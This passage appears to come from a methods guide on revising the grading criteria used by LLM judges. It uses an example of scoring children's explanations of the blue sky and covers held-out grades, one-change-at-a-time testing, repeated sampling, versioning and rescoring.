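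Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but they shared about two thirds of their errors. Human graders disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, 8.4 times the rate for answers on which the judges agreed. These figures support having people grade the answers that divide the judges, but the developer also needs people to grade some of the answers on which the judges agree, because both judges may have made the same error.

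### Testing the developer's new set

The developer collects 200 explanations of the blue sky, some of them false or dull, from several models. Three parents decide whether each one would hold a five-year-old's interest, and a physics teacher checks the science. The developer may read 100 of the explanations while revising the criteria, but does not look at the other 100 or their grades until the test.

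The parents should answer the question in their own terms, without seeing the new description of Engagingness. If they grade by that description, their agreement with the judge will show only that both can follow it. People's scores can also shift with a rubric's wording. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* warns that editing a rubric may make both human and automated scoring more accurate but still make the two disagree.

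The developer can use held-back grades to check whether the judge now agrees more closely with these parents. Checking whether the parents are right about children takes a different test, such as reading a few explanations to five-year-olds. The held-back grades also become a less reliable test each time the developer looks at the results and revises the criteria again.

Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the risk with a model they trained on rubric scores. They chose the best of ten saved versions using 81 requests, and on those same requests it scored 0.039 higher than the original model. With fresh responses and a different judge, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be chance. Since both the responses and the judge changed, choosing the version on those 81 requests may not explain the whole drop. The developer can avoid the problem by setting aside a last batch of graded explanations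 for a single final test.

**Testing one change at a time shows which changes help.** If the developer merges the language criteria, rewords Engagingness and triples the weight of Accuracy together, and the results improve, the developer can't tell which change helped. A merge is itself two changes if it also reduces the weight of language. When Aich and colleagues merged criteria, they gave the new criterion the sum of the old weights, so only the wording changed. The developer can do the same, test the result, and then lower the weight separately. Separate tests can't show how the changes work together, so the complete new set needs its own test.

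The old and new criteria are best compared on the same explanations. In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%, but the reliability coefficient KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the responses varied in quality. If the developer tested the old criteria on last month's explanations and the new ones on this month's, a change in KR-20 caused by the explanations could be mistaken for an effect of the revision.

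Suppose the old and new wordings of Engagingness give these invented results on the 100 held-back explanations:

| | New wording matches the parents | New wording doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording matches the parents | 62 | 8 |
| Old wording doesn't match | 14 | 16 |

With the new wording, agreement rises from 70% to 76%, as 14 verdicts become correct and 8 become incorrect. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if each of the 22 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. With 400 explanations and the same proportions, the split would be 56 to 32, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

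The developer should grade every explanation several times with each wording, because judges change some verdicts even when the criteria stay the same. In a check on UltraFeedback, Roy and colleagues sampled a judge's verdicts repeatedly without changing the criteria, and about 60% of the cases it had got wrong became correct. A developer who rewrote a criterion and then regraded only the failures would have credited the new wording with those corrections. Roy and colleagues used the majority of five verdicts instead of a single verdict.

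It also helps to count wrongly given credit and wrongly withheld credit separately for each criterion. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but missed 0.1% of the points they contained. Of its 85 errors, 25 came from five of the 130 checklist items. A single accuracy figure would not have shown that the judge was too generous or which items to rewrite first.

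Also grading the explanations without criteria shows whether either set is worth having. Adding a few trick explanations shows whether the new wording is easier to exploit. For example, if Engagingness now rewards anything that gives the child something to guess, the test should include "Can you guess what I had for lunch?" Even if none of these tricks earns a high score, another one may.

**Versions.** Each time the set changes, the developer saves a numbered copy of the criteria, score levels, examples, weights and scoring formula. The record should also include the judge's prompt, model and settings, because a revision can help one judge and hurt another. When Rao and Callison-Burch removed graded examples from their chatbot test, exact agreement with the reference labels fell by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but rose by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran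 each setup once, so some of these differences may be noise. Saved versions let the developer undo a change that didn't help, though they don't show whether it helped.

**Rescoring.** Totals from different versions are on different scales, even if both run from 0 to 10. Take Text A and Text B, the two explanations whose order changed when the developer merged the language criteria. Suppose an old prompt produced Text B and a new prompt produced Text A:

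| | Text B, old prompt | Text A, new prompt | Apparent effect of the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scored with the old set | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Both scored with the new set | 6.0 | 6.67 | +0.67 |
| B scored with the old set, A with the new | 6.5 | 6.67 | +0.17 |

The last row compares the developer's saved total with today's total, so its result of +0.17 can't be used to compare the prompts. For that, the developer has to rescore the earlier explanations with the new set of criteria and the current judge, which is possible only if the explanations were saved along with their totals.

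Rescoring makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show which set of criteria is right. Here the old set favours the old prompt and the new set favours the new one. To choose between the sets, the developer can ask the parents and the physics teacher which of the two explanations they would rather read to a child, and repeat this with many more pairs. Some pairs should be recent, because of criteria drift and because a new prompt may produce faults that nobody had seen when the parents graded the first 200.
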